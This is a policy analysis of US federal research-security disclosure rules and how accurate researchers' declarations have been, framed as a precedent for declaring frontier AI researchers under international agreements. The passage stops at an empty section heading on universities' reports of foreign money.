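# US research-security disclosure rules as a precedent for declaring AI researchers

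## Why did the United States start checking scientists' foreign ties?

In the United States, scientists who work on federal research grants must tell the funding agency about their other posts, funding and support, both domestic and foreign. These statements are called disclosures, and scientists submit them through their employers. Scientists have long had to disclose outside funding, but for years agencies audited the disclosures only occasionally. That changed in 2018, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, warned universities that some of their scientists were hiding foreign money and told them to expect questions about particular people. Other agencies followed, the Justice Department charged some researchers with crimes, and Congress wrote the disclosure requirement into law. Most of the cases involved China.

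The US disclosure rules are relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposed international agreements would restrict or supervise work on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and the parties might need to know who does that work. States or companies would have to declare their researchers, and everyone else would have to decide how far to believe the declarations. The American rules are a large recent attempt to track scientists' affiliations through self-reporting, and they have left a record of errors, detection, punishment and backlash. One important difference is that American scientists report to a domestic agency that can withhold money, whereas states or companies would make declarations under an international agreement to recipients that might have no such power over them.

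### How a federal grant works

A federal grant for university research normally goes to the university, not to the scientist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process in *Research Security* (2026). An agency publishes a call for applications, research institutions apply, and the money reaches scientists through the institutions that employ them. The scientist fills in a biographical sketch (training, appointments, positions) and a list of current and pending support (the resources available for the scientist's research, from any source), and the institution submits both.

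Agencies use these disclosures to judge whether scientists are qualified, whether they have time for the project, and whether somebody else is already paying for it. If an agency suspects an omission, the institution usually answers, because it is the applicant and recipient of the grant. This is awkward for the institution, which speaks for the scientist but depends on the agency for future grants.

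NIH had a budget of about $39 billion in 2019, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research across the sciences, had about $8 billion. Both figures come from *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a study that NSF commissioned from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. According to GAO, NIH, NSF, the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NASA together distributed more than 94 percent of federal money for research at universities, medical centers and similar institutions in fiscal year 2023.

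Funding agencies can reject an application, end a grant or bar someone from future awards, but they cannot bring criminal charges. The Justice Department, whose investigative arm is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), has that power. Agencies can refer cases to law enforcement when they suspect that an omission was deliberate.

### Talent programs and second appointments

A talent program is a foreign government's scheme that pays researchers abroad to take posts or do work. Governments ran recruitment schemes long before American officials began to worry about them. JASON listed the Humboldt fellowships, which bring established researchers to Germany for up to 18 months; a British fund, initially $130 million, to attract foreign scientists; $94 million of Canadian money for research chairs; and a French scheme that offered climate scientists $50 million and cited American climate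 policy as a reason to come. Some schemes aim to bring a country's own emigrants home, while others recruit foreigners with no previous connection to the country. JASON saw nothing intrinsically wrong with any of this and pointed out that American universities recruit in much the same way, with named chairs, start-up funds and help with housing.

China has many such programs. The best known, the Thousand Talents Program, began in 2008 and sought scientists who could make breakthroughs in key technologies or strengthen high-tech industries. Some foreign offers let a professor keep an American job and take a second post overseas, with its own title, laboratory, students and research money. JASON described American academics who had split their research between two countries in this way, though it thought comparatively few had moved or split their work.

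Federal policy gave scientists little reason to regard foreign work as suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that the government generally encouraged international collaboration, and that by March 2025 the United States had nearly 60 bilateral science agreements in force, with more than 2,000 sub-agreements under them. This encouragement did not amount to approval of a second salary, but a scientist with a visiting chair in Shanghai could reasonably have seen the post as an ordinary part of an international career. That affects how to interpret the omissions that came to light later.

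### What worried officials

Concern that foreign governments were exploiting open laboratories goes back at least to the 1940s and intensified in the early 1980s over Soviet use of American science. The FBI published warnings about universities in 2011 and 2015. By 2018 relations with China had become much more confrontational. In March the US Trade Representative announced the results of an investigation into Chinese trade practices, and in June the White House published a report on what it called China's economic aggression. NIH had also found that foreign actors were involved in a series of violations of its policies.

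In a letter to the institutions it funds, NIH (2018) raised three concerns. Some researchers had not disclosed substantial resources from other organizations, including foreign governments. Some peer reviewers, the outside scientists who judge grant applications, had shared confidential information from those applications. Intellectual property from applications or funded research was also going to other entities, including other countries.

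The first concern is partly about accounting. An agency that does not know about a foreign grant may fund experiments that the grant already covers. If the scientist also owes a foreign employer several months of work a year, the agency may be paying for time the scientist does not have. Administrators call this a conflict of commitment, which means that someone owes time or duty to two employers or funders and cannot meet both obligations. Such a conflict can exist even if the scientist has no financial stake in the results.

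Officials also worried about "shadow labs", second laboratories abroad that duplicated a scientist's American one. JASON explained that the institution where the work took place owns the resulting intellectual property, so a researcher who takes samples or software to a foreign laboratory against the rules commits theft, even if the researcher invented them and runs both laboratories. Peer review poses another risk because grant applications describe experiments that nobody has yet done or published. A reviewer who passes an application to a competitor gives away the idea before the applicant can use it.

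Contracts from China's Thousand Talents program made these worries more concrete. In November 2019, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report that reproduced details of such contracts and included case studies of participants. Officials from NIH, NSF and the FBI testified at its hearing, *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans*. According to the Department of Justice's *The China Initiative* (2020), recruits generally signed agreements that required them to produce scientific results, publish them in the Chinese sponsor's name, let the sponsor claim the intellectual property, and recruit other scientists. In return, they might receive generous pay, a prestigious title and a custom-built laboratory.

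Some contracts also forbade the scientist to tell the home institution about the arrangement. JASON thought this especially dangerous because a scientist who complies misleads an employer and perhaps a federal agency, and the sponsor can then threaten exposure to obtain things the scientist would never have agreed to at the start. China's National Intelligence Law, updated in 2017, adds to the pressure by requiring citizens and organizations to assist the security services on request.

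There is a serious argument for requiring disclosure even if no one has stolen a secret. The Department of Justice conceded that membership of a talent program was "not per se illegal" and that the research might not qualify as a trade secret. It objected that concealment left institutions unable to screen for conflicts. An agency or university can ask about hours, ownership and overlap only if it knows about a foreign post, and it may well decide that the post is harmless.

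The government knew much less about how often any of this happened. In 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours, but that figure wasn't limited to university cases. According to the same review, ten academics were charged that year. JASON, whose members saw classified as well as public evidence, found enough verified instances to justify concern and action and thought the situation was getting worse, but called the scale and scope of the problem "poorly defined". Its members thought some of what intelligence and police officials had described to them as theft looked like ordinary academic generosity, such as a professor helping a former postdoctoral researcher start a laboratory in another country.

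In *Statement on Protecting the Integrity of U.S. Biomedical Research* (2018), published three days after the letter, NIH director Francis Collins described the overwhelming majority of researchers on NIH grants, American or foreign-born, as honest and hard-working.

### The case for open research

Defenders of openness could point to a policy that had survived the Cold War. In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in response to Eastern Bloc efforts to acquire American technology. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, not proprietary or industrial development. Under the directive, the products of such research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the research. It may not impose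 other restrictions on unclassified federally funded work unless a statute provides for them.

The directive's reasoning is that openness makes a country stronger. Scientists advance by reading, checking and building on one another's work, so a country that slows this exchange to hinder a rival also slows its own progress. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed the directive for the Bush administration in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and Ashton Carter did so at the Defense Department in 2010.

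JASON also argued that measures that make foreign students feel unwelcome drive away talent. Between 1995 and 2015, the number of full-time graduate students in computer science in the United States rose from 8,627 to 12,539 among Americans and from 7,883 to 45,970 among international students. About 80 percent of foreign students who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States reported a definite commitment to work or further training in the country, as did 83 percent of those from China. JASON saw early signs that the flow from China was weakening, partly because of better offers there, and partly because of stricter visas and a sense of hostility in the United States. It warned against profiling and insisted on judging émigrés by their own actions.

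So JASON advised against restricting new areas of unclassified research. It recommended strict protection for narrowly defined secrets and openness elsewhere. It also recommended broadening the idea of research integrity to include disclosure. Scientists would disclose all their commitments and potential conflicts of interest, and agencies and universities would treat a failure to disclose as a presumptive violation, with consequences like those for scientific misconduct. The Senate staff report, by contrast, urged the administration to consider updating NSDD-189 and adding limited restrictions on fundamental research, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

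JASON's approach largely prevailed. The Congressional Research Service describes current policy as aimed mainly at researchers' relationships and behavior, with few direct limits on what they may study or publish. Because the government had promised not to restrict the results of open research, it had to rely on knowing whom researchers worked for, which made two grant forms very important. The two camps therefore disagreed less about disclosure itself than about how clear the rules had been and what should happen to scientists who broke them.

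### From NIH's letter to the common forms

NIH and the Department of Justice began enforcement efforts at almost the same time, but with different aims. NIH said in slides about its work that it sought to "mitigate and prevent (more than criminalize)". One goal of the Department's new China Initiative was to develop an enforcement strategy against "non-traditional collectors", a term that included researchers in universities and laboratories whom it believed China was co-opting to transfer technology. The two efforts overlapped. NIH's letter encouraged universities to arrange briefings with their local FBI office, and the FBI and prosecutors worked with the grant-making agencies.

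The main events ran as follows.

- **August 2018.** Collins signed NIH's letter on August 20. It went to more than 10,000 institutions, according to AAMC's *NIH Concerns and Actions Related to Undue Foreign Influence* (2019), a briefing by the Association of American Medical Colleges.
- **November 2018.** Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on November 1, shortly before leaving office, as Lawfare reported. It covered trade-secret theft, hacking and foreign investment as well as academic cases.
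- **January 2021.** Congress required every federal research agency to collect disclosures of current and pending support from applicants. On January 14 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which told agencies to standardize their disclosure policies, share information about violations and make large research institutions run security programs.
- **February 2022.** Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative on February 23. Olsen, in *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but accepted that grouping cases under that name had fed a "harmful perception" of a lower standard for prosecuting conduct linked to China. He promised closer supervision of academic cases and said that voluntary correction of past omissions would count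 against prosecution.
- **August 2022.** The CHIPS and Science Act added rules against "malign" talent programs, roughly those run from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that reward conduct such as the unauthorized transfer of intellectual property. It also required agencies to apply the rules without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin.
- **November 2023.** NSF published common versions of the biographical sketch and the current and pending support form for use across the government. By August 2025, GAO found, four of the five largest research funders had adopted them. NIH, which had started the whole effort seven years earlier, was the exception, and planned to switch by January 2026.

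## What exactly must a researcher declare?

Scientists who lead federally funded projects must now list every post they hold, paid or unpaid, and almost every resource that supports their research, financial or not. They must certify that they do not belong to a malign foreign talent program and that the lists are accurate and complete. Before 2018, funding agencies asked about jobs and grants in narrower terms, and scientists had to guess whether an honorary title or a student on a foreign scholarship counted.

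### Where the duty comes from

The main statute is section 223 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. Although it is part of the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy, it applies to every federal research agency. NSPM-33, issued about two weeks later, added foreign talent programs to the list of concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service, the resulting policy bars certain federal employees from joining these programs and requires researchers to disclose any participation.

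Neither document tells researchers what to enter in each field of the disclosure forms. In January 2022 the White House's National Science and Technology Council issued guidance on who must disclose what, how to correct a mistake, and how far agencies may depart from the common rules. NSF's *Pre- and Post-award Disclosures Relating to the Biographical Sketch*, the official home of the common forms, now links to a newer table of reportable activities that entirely replaces the one in the 2022 guidance.

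Agencies adopted the common forms slowly. In *Policy Regarding Use of Common Disclosure Forms*, Prabhakar (2024), then director of the White House science office, gave every agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research 90 days to submit a plan for using the forms. Agencies could deviate for legal or other compelling reasons if the White House budget office approved. NSF had required scientists to prepare both documents in SciENcv, a federal online tool, since October 2023. North Carolina State University's guide for its own scientists, *Disclosures in Federal Agency Forms*, shows that NIH, the Energy Department and the Agriculture Department's research institute also required SciENcv by January 2026. Applicants for Defense Department funding still had to look up the instructions in each funding call.

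### Who files

Section 223 applies to "covered individuals", people who contribute in a substantive, meaningful way to the scientific development or execution of a project and whom the agency designates as covered. Applications list them as senior or key persons, usually the principal investigator, any co-investigators and a few others. Each person completes both forms.

Most people in a laboratory file nothing. NASA, for example, seldom asks students for statements of current and pending support. It does not ask co-investigators for them if they work at foreign institutions or will spend less than a tenth of their time on the project. A doctoral student might run most of the experiments without filing a disclosure, although the professor may have to disclose the student.

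### What goes on the forms

Since 2018 the biographical sketch has become the main record of outside ties. NC State tells its scientists to list adjunct, visiting, guest, honorary and volunteer positions, affiliations with foreign governments or talent programs, and management roles in small businesses. It also tells them to include editorships in sketches for NSF.

Current and pending support is harder to fill in. Scientists list their grants and proposals, with the funder, amount, dates and promised months of work for each. They also list consulting income, research salaries from elsewhere, awards from their own university, and in-kind support such as laboratory space, equipment, supplies, employees and students. NIH also asks for any travel worth more than $5,000 a year that a foreign institution or government pays for. A program officer can add up the months to check whether the applicant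 has promised more time than they have.

A third place to disclose support is the application's Facilities and Other Resources section, which covers support that the scientist will use on the proposed project. Support for other projects belongs under current and pending support, so the same microscope can be listed in one section in one application and in the other section in the next.

NSF applicants must disclose contracts with talent programs sponsored by foreign governments. They must also disclose any support that such a program funds indirectly, so a scientist who never joined a program but receives its money through a university still has to report it.

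### Updating and signing

NSF requires disclosures at several stages of a grant. Researchers file disclosures with the proposal and file their current and pending support again before the program officer recommends funding. In each annual and final report, they must say whether they have acquired new active support. If the university discovers after the award that an entry was missing from the proposal, it has 30 days to tell NSF.

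Scientists certify that both forms are current, accurate and complete, and that they are not party to a malign foreign talent program. The CHIPS and Science Act defines such a program by two tests. First, the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an entity based in one, or an institution or program on a Defense Department list. Second, the scientist must receive something of value, which can be a title or a promise of future pay, in return for an objectionable commitment. Such commitments include transferring intellectual property without authorization, recruiting other researchers, hiding the arrangement from an employer, or signing a contract that is almost impossible to leave. Congress exempted ordinary activities such as conference talks, joint publication and advising a foreign student, unless a listed institution or program funds or runs them.

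People who belong to a malign program cannot serve as senior or key persons on NSF projects. Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements* adds that since mid-2025, lead investigators on awards made from May 20, 2024 have had to recertify every year that they do not belong to one. The Agriculture Department's research institute also asks about the previous ten years. A scientist who left such a program in 2020 could therefore truthfully sign NSF's certification but not the Agriculture Department's, despite five years of work on common rules.

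### What a false statement costs

An agency may reject an application if the support a scientist discloses breaks the law or the agency's own terms. Section 223 reserves harsher measures for people who knowingly leave something out. The agency can suspend or end the grant, bar the scientist temporarily or permanently from its own funding or from all federal research funding, and refer the case to its inspector general or to law enforcement.

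Congress gave universities more protection than individual researchers. An agency can act against a university only in limited circumstances, for instance if the university failed to tell its scientists about the duty to disclose, or knew of an omission and did nothing. Outside section 223, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison if the statement is material, meaning able to influence the agency's decision. A false certification can also lead to a civil suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss.

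All of this depends on what the scientist knew, and it is hard to show that someone knowingly omitted an item if the instructions did not clearly require it.

### What scientists had to disclose before 2018

NIH's Grants Policy Statement at the time defined "other support" as all financial resources, from any source, available in direct support of a person's research. Applicants could leave out prizes, gifts and training awards. They listed their positions and honors on the biographical sketch, but its instructions did not mention unpaid, visiting or foreign posts.

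NSF's proposal guide was broader in one respect, because it required applicants to list every project that took up part of their time, even if it paid them no salary. It named foreign governments among the possible sources of support. Since the requirement depended on time, applicants would have found it hard to honestly omit a second laboratory abroad.

In July 2019 NIH published a notice that removed much of the doubt. NIH explained that "other support" covered all resources related to a scientist's research, whether or not they had monetary value and wherever the scientist used them. Positions included unpaid titled academic posts, such as adjunct, visiting and honorary ones. NIH presented this as a reminder of existing policy, just as Collins had used his 2018 letter to reaffirm rules he considered long-standing.

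NIH's position that it was only reminding researchers of existing duties is largely right about money. A research grant from a Chinese foundation was a financial resource on any reading of the old text, and a scientist who hid one could not fairly blame the wording. NIH's position is much weaker for everything else. The Congressional Research Service treats the later duty to disclose non-financial support as an expansion of what most agencies had required. It also cites a GAO finding that, as of fiscal year 2018, most agencies neither asked applicants about non-financial conflicts of interest nor had policies for dealing with them. Conflicts of commitment are often non-financial. The agencies were asking mainly about money although they were worried about researchers' time and loyalty, and this mismatch later weakened several criminal cases.

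NIH once exempted gifts from disclosure, but NC State now tells its scientists to list gift-funded projects if anyone performs work on them.

### An invented example

Suppose a professor of materials science at an American university is applying for a federal grant. She spends two months each summer at a university in Shanghai, hosts a visiting doctoral student funded by a Chinese government scholarship, and serves unpaid on a journal's editorial board.

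A researcher who takes a two-month summer post at a university in Shanghai must now list it on her biographical sketch, whether or not it pays. If the university gives her a research salary, a laboratory or assistants, she must list those under current and pending support, along with the two months. She must also disclose if the offer comes through a government talent program, and she may be ineligible altogether if the contract requires her to conceal it. Before 2018, NSF clearly wanted her to report research in Shanghai because it took up her time, and NIH clearly wanted her to report a Chinese grant. Her title there was probably a "position" on the NIH form, though she might have thought a summer appointment was too minor to count. It was also unclear whether she had to report a salary that came without a grant.

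The student is harder to classify because where he is declared depends on what he works on. If he will work on the project in the application, he belongs in the Facilities section, where NSF wants applicants to mention students and visitors supported by foreign governments or institutions. If he works on something else, he is an in-kind resource and belongs under current and pending support. If he does both, the applicant would be wise to mention him in both places. Under the old NIH definition, she could honestly have concluded that she had nothing to report, since China paid the student and her laboratory received no funds.

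Whether she must declare the journal depends on the agency. NC State explicitly lists editorships only for NSF. For NIH, serving on an editorial board would have to count as a volunteer position or a professional affiliation, which is a reasonable interpretation but not an explicit rule. She should list it on the biographical sketch anyway. She doesn't need to list it under current and pending support unless it brings her money or help with her research. Before 2018, NSF applicants could mention such service among a few "synergistic activities", but they chose the examples themselves, so nobody could have called leaving out a journal a false statement.

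The older rules clearly covered only part of one of her three ties. Current rules cover all three fairly well, though she would need to read the instructions closely to report them correctly.

### What is still unclear

The agencies have mostly dealt with doubt about what to declare by lengthening the list. Applicants now see "appointments", "positions" and "affiliations" side by side, without an obvious boundary between them. It is easy to tell that a titled chair counts, but much harder to tell whether an invitation to advise a foreign institute once a year, without a title or a contract, does too.

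Consulting is difficult for a different reason. NSF requires scientists to disclose it in any of three situations: they will perform research for the client; the work relates to their own research and could affect funding, time or scientific integrity; or the contract requires them to conceal the relationship. The first and third are matters of fact, but the second requires scientists to judge whether their own outside income might compromise them, which people don't do reliably. For NIH, NC State uses a simpler rule, consulting agreements related to the investigator's research, which covers more agreements and leaves less to interpretation.

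In-kind support may be the least settled category. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes it as space, equipment or people that a scientist receives in exchange for a commitment of time or resources. NC State tells its scientists to report such help with or without a time commitment. A colleague's free loan of a sequencing machine is therefore reportable under NC State's rule but not under the CRS description. A university will naturally advise over-reporting, because an unnecessary entry does it little harm, but agencies then receive longer forms in which the important entries are harder to see.

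Despite the common forms, agencies still differ in what they ask, so a scientist with grants from three agencies can face three slightly different questions about the same stay in Shanghai. NASA, for example, asks investigators to list support from Chinese universities and Chinese-owned companies at every level of a project, even if no money changes hands, because a separate law limits its dealings with China.

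### The burden on universities

Each senior person files two forms, so a proposal with ten senior people needs twenty. SciENcv lets scientists reuse their entries, and a link to ORCID, a system of permanent identifiers for researchers, can fill in part of the biographical sketch. Scientists still have to work out whether a borrowed laboratory must be declared.

Federal agencies must print an estimate of the time burden on each form. Universities tend to count related work too, such as training, software, advice to worried faculty, and staff time spent comparing the entries with the university's own records. COGR, an association of research universities, surveyed its members in 2022 and projected that the new disclosure rules would cost research institutions more than $50 million in the first year. The projected average was over $100,000 at smaller institutions and over $400,000 at larger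 ones, and much of it would recur every year. COGR's members had an interest in a high figure, and the survey predated the final forms. $50 million is also small compared with the federal research budget. The burden falls hardest on small universities, which need much the same expertise as large ones but have fewer grants to spread the cost over.

### Affiliation as a test

If a rule lists what researchers must declare, a foreign sponsor can design an arrangement that fits none of the items. The House Select Committee on China has reported that its investigations found efforts to obscure relevant relationships and give officials incomplete or misleading information. One answer is to ask a single broad question about affiliation, which Congress nearly did.

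In August 2025, John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, proposed adding the SAFE Research Act to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) would have barred federal science grants to researchers who had been affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" in the previous five years, or whose collaborators had. It made an exception for ties that ended within 90 days of the law's enactment. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of travel to China and the other adversary countries, conferences with entities there, and gifts of any value from them.

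The problem was the definitions. The definition of an affiliation was partly circular: "any affiliation, partnership, agreement, other research or teaching relationship", or a similar transaction. A hostile entity could be one on any of a dozen government lists. It could also be an unlisted entity that was under the jurisdiction or influence of an adversary government and supported certain functions, including academic work that materially contributed to weapons development or intelligence. Because every Chinese university is under Chinese jurisdiction, a scientist applying the test would have had to know what each university's other departments were doing.

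In the example, the journal might have counted as one of the professor's affiliations if a Chinese university published it. Her visiting student would have counted as a collaborator if he remained enrolled in China, and she could have lost the grant because of his university's status. The CHIPS Act, by contrast, exempted advising foreign students.

AAU, an association of leading research universities, objected that the definitions were enormously broad and conflicted with policies Congress had already written. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the universities also warned that institutions would in practice have to end many international relationships to keep their federal money. AAMC called the bill duplicative as well as too broad. These groups represent the institutions that the law would have bound, but they were right about the drafting. The House passed the measure,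 but negotiators left it out of the final act.

### Named lists

Canada asks researchers a narrower question. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, which took effect in 2024, applies to projects that aim to advance a technology on a published list, which includes artificial intelligence. Such a project is ineligible for money from the main federal research funders if any researcher on it is affiliated with, or receives funding or in-kind support from, an institution on a second published list. The second list began with about a hundred institutions, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian or Iranian. Researchers attest that they have no such tie. They can look up an institution before they sign, and an official can check their answer against the same list. But the policy misses unlisted institutions, including any that a government sets up to avoid the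 list.

American policy has moved in the same direction. In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced a replacement bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (Moolenaar, 2026), which drops the affiliation test and relies on lists instead. It would ban federally funded collaboration with entities on 14 named government lists, or on similar lists that officials designate, and with individuals "associated with" those entities. *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*, an update from NAICU, the association of private colleges, reported that he had also filed this text as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The House vote on the whole defense bill was 216 to 212, according to the CHRO Association's *NDAA Buyback Fight Moves to the Senate*. In mid-October the two chambers still had separate versions, and the Senate's was the one its Armed Services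 Committee had approved. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

On July 8, 2026, without waiting for Congress, NSF announced a ban on using its funds for collaboration with entities on 12 lists. The ban replaces what Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described as case-by-case approval. Senior and key persons may not hold a post with a listed entity or take research support from one while their award lasts, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Starting in fiscal year 2027, they and their universities will certify compliance when they submit a proposal. A scientist can therefore no longer satisfy NSF just by disclosing a tie to a listed entity.

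A list identifies which institutions count but doesn't define what counts as a tie to them. The University of Kentucky warned its scientists that NSF had not yet defined "collaboration" and seemed to read it broadly, perhaps broadly enough to include co-authorship. The law firm Steptoe was already advising universities, in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, to review their partnerships because of possible liability under the False Claims Act.

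## How accurate were the declarations?

Nobody knows what share of American scientists' disclosures were wrong. NIH's detailed figures cover only scientists it already had reason to suspect, and most of them had left out something serious. Those confirmed cases amount to fewer than one in 200 of the people who lead NIH-funded projects in a typical recent year. For doctors' income from industry, however, researchers can check disclosures against the companies' records. In two studies that did this, at least half of the doctors with something to disclose had not disclosed it.

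### What NIH found

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists by June 12, 2026. NIH contacted the institutions of 273 of them. It found at least one serious violation in 236 of these cases (86.4 percent) and no violation in 10 (3.7 percent). Serious violations were undisclosed grant support, talent awards, equity, patents or other financial conflicts of interest.

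| What the scientist had not disclosed | Contacted cases | Share of all 273 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign affiliation | 238 | 87.2% |
| Grant support | 197 | 72.2% |
| Talent award | 140 | 51.3% |
| Equity, patent or other significant financial interest | 54 | 19.8% |

The rows add up to 629, more than two per case, because one arrangement often involved several omissions. A post at a Chinese university might come with a talent award and a research grant, and a scientist who hid the post usually had to hide the rest. China was the country of concern in 243 of the 273 cases.

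An undisclosed affiliation is not a serious violation by itself, so a scientist who left out only an honorary title is not among the 236. In another 27 cases, NIH had neither found a serious violation nor cleared the scientist. Some of these probably involved minor omissions, which GAO says an institution can correct administratively. Others may be undecided, since NIH still had 26 reviews open.

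The proportions have hardly changed since October 2024, when an earlier edition of *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Lauer and Valdez, 2024) listed 263 contacted cases, 228 with a serious violation and seven with none. Over the next 20 months, NIH received allegations about 64 more scientists but added only ten contacted cases.

Valdez (2025), in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference*, told Congress that NIH closes most of its reviews internally, without writing to anyone. GAO's analysis counts these allegations as "no violation", but NIH uses that label only for cases where it contacted someone and its review found nothing. Counting all 721 scientists lowers the share with a serious violation from 86 to 33 percent. That figure isn't quite right either, because NIH may close an allegation that is true but too minor or too hard to prove.

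### Why 86 percent is not an error rate

NIH usually contacts an institution because it already has evidence, such as a journal article in which the scientist thanks a Chinese funder that is missing from the grant file. The 86 percent therefore measures how often NIH's suspicions were justified. If NIH chose its cases equally well, the figure would be the same whether one scientist in a thousand hid a foreign tie or one in ten did.

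Calculating an error rate requires a count of all the scientists who filed disclosures. The nearest available figures come from a study by Yale researchers in the medical journal JAMA, described in the news report *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota. The number of principal investigators with NIH grants rose from 41,357 in 2016 to 52,137 in 2024, then fell to 50,043 in 2025. Dividing the 236 confirmed cases by the 2024 number gives 0.45 percent, or about one investigator in 220.

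This calculation divides cases accumulated over eight years by the number of investigators NIH funded in a single year, 52,137. Scientists win and lose grants, so NIH must have funded more people over the whole period than in any one year. If it funded 100,000 different investigators, for example, the confirmed share would be 0.24 percent.

The larger problem is that NIH did not check everyone else. The 236 cases set a minimum for the number of scientists with serious violations, and the true number depends on how many NIH missed:

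true share = confirmed share ÷ chance that NIH catches a violator

If NIH caught half of all violators, the true share of investigators who broke the rules would be about 0.9 percent. If it caught a tenth, the share would be 4.5 percent. Nobody has measured what fraction it caught. Lauer, then head of NIH's outside grant programs, wrote in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (2021) that violators were "a small proportion" of scientists at American institutions. He was probably right, since even 4.5 percent is small, but that rate would mean more than 2,000 investigators.

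The number of scientists who had anything foreign to disclose also matters. Most investigators presumably have no post or grant abroad, so their blank entries would be accurate whether or not they tried to be honest. If 5 percent of investigators do have such a tie, an overall omission rate of 0.45 percent would mean that 9 percent of those with a tie left it out. The overall rate helps show how far to trust a blank entry, but the rate among people with ties shows how well disclosure works when there is something to disclose.

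A random audit would answer much of this question. An agency would pick a few hundred disclosures at random, check each against contracts, publications and foreign grant records, and publish the number of errors. None of the NIH, NSF or inspector-general figures in this section comes from such an audit. GAO reports that NIH and NASA review a scientist when someone raises a concern, while NSF and the Defense Department also check proposals against public and commercial data. NSF and the Defense Department could calculate an error rate from those wider checks if they counted the proposals they checked and the mistakes they found. NIH visits institutions, but mainly to see whether they understand and follow the rules.

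### What the inspectors general counted

Each large agency has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with its own investigators. NSF's inspector general reported that it was still investigating people who had failed to disclose foreign funding, affiliations and talent-program posts (NSF OIG, 2025). In one of its cases, described by the legal news site JD Supra, NSF suspended four awards at a university because three lead investigators had not disclosed all their current and pending support. Such cases show that omissions happen, but it isn't possible to tell how often without knowing how many disclosures were examined.

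The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, came closer to an answer. Between October 2020 and January 2021, *Opportunities Exist To Strengthen NIH Grantees’ Oversight* (2022) surveyed 773 institutions with NIH grants, and 617 replied. Of the 575 that answered a question about undisclosed foreign support, 18 percent had found at least one investigator with such support in the previous two years. For undisclosed foreign financial interests, the figure was 15 percent of 565.

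These percentages have a proper denominator, but they count institutions, so they give almost no indication of how many scientists left something out. A medical school with 2,000 investigators and one omission counts the same as a small institute where half the staff left something out. The survey probably also understates how many institutions had a problem, because 21 percent relied solely on what investigators told them and only 38 percent compared disclosures of support with the results of outside searches.

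### Doctors and industry money

Unlike foreign posts, payments to doctors from drug and device companies can be checked against an independent record in the United States. The companies must report them to Open Payments, a federal database that anyone can search. Researchers can therefore look for payments that doctors left out of their disclosures to journals and medical societies.

*Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) examined 149 doctors who had helped write guidelines on eye care and said they had nothing to disclose. Companies had reported payments to 81 of them, or 54 percent. This error rate applies only to doctors who declared nothing, not to guideline authors in general, because the group did not include doctors who disclosed something.

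*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers 247 American doctors who published on pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. Of these, 149 had received more than $100 from industry over the relevant three years. Only 28 of the 149 disclosed a conflict of interest, while 101 said explicitly that they had none and 20 made no statement. Of the 121 who disclosed no conflict, 54 had received between $100 and $1,000, which a person could easily forget or consider irrelevant. Even without those 54, the doctors who disclosed no conflict outnumbered those who disclosed one by more than two to one.

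The choice of denominator matters most in *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, a study of 683 speakers and co-authors at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 165 had a significant industry tie, and 82 of the 165 disclosed nothing. The 82 are half of the people with a significant tie but only 12 percent of everyone studied, and the study counts all 683 when it reports that 88 percent disclosed properly. Of those who did disclose something, 45 percent left out a payment from some company, so fewer than a third of the people with a significant tie disclosed everything.

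| Study | People who disclosed no tie despite recorded payments | Share of everyone studied | Share of those with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* | 121 | 49% of 247 | 81% of 149 |
| *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* | 82 | 12% of 683 | 50% of 165 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 81 | 54% of 149, all of whom had disclosed nothing | Not applicable |

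Applying these rates to federal grants would be a mistake. Journals and societies often ask only about relevant interests, so a doctor may leave out a payment without breaking a rule. Journals and societies also can't prosecute anyone, so a scientist who signs a federal form has more reason to be careful. But doctors know that companies report the payments and that anyone can look them up, whereas a scientist with a second job in Shanghai could reasonably expect that nobody would look it up. The studies do show that omissions can be very common even when there is no foreign government or secret contract involved and not much reason to hide anything.

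### Universities' own reports of foreign money

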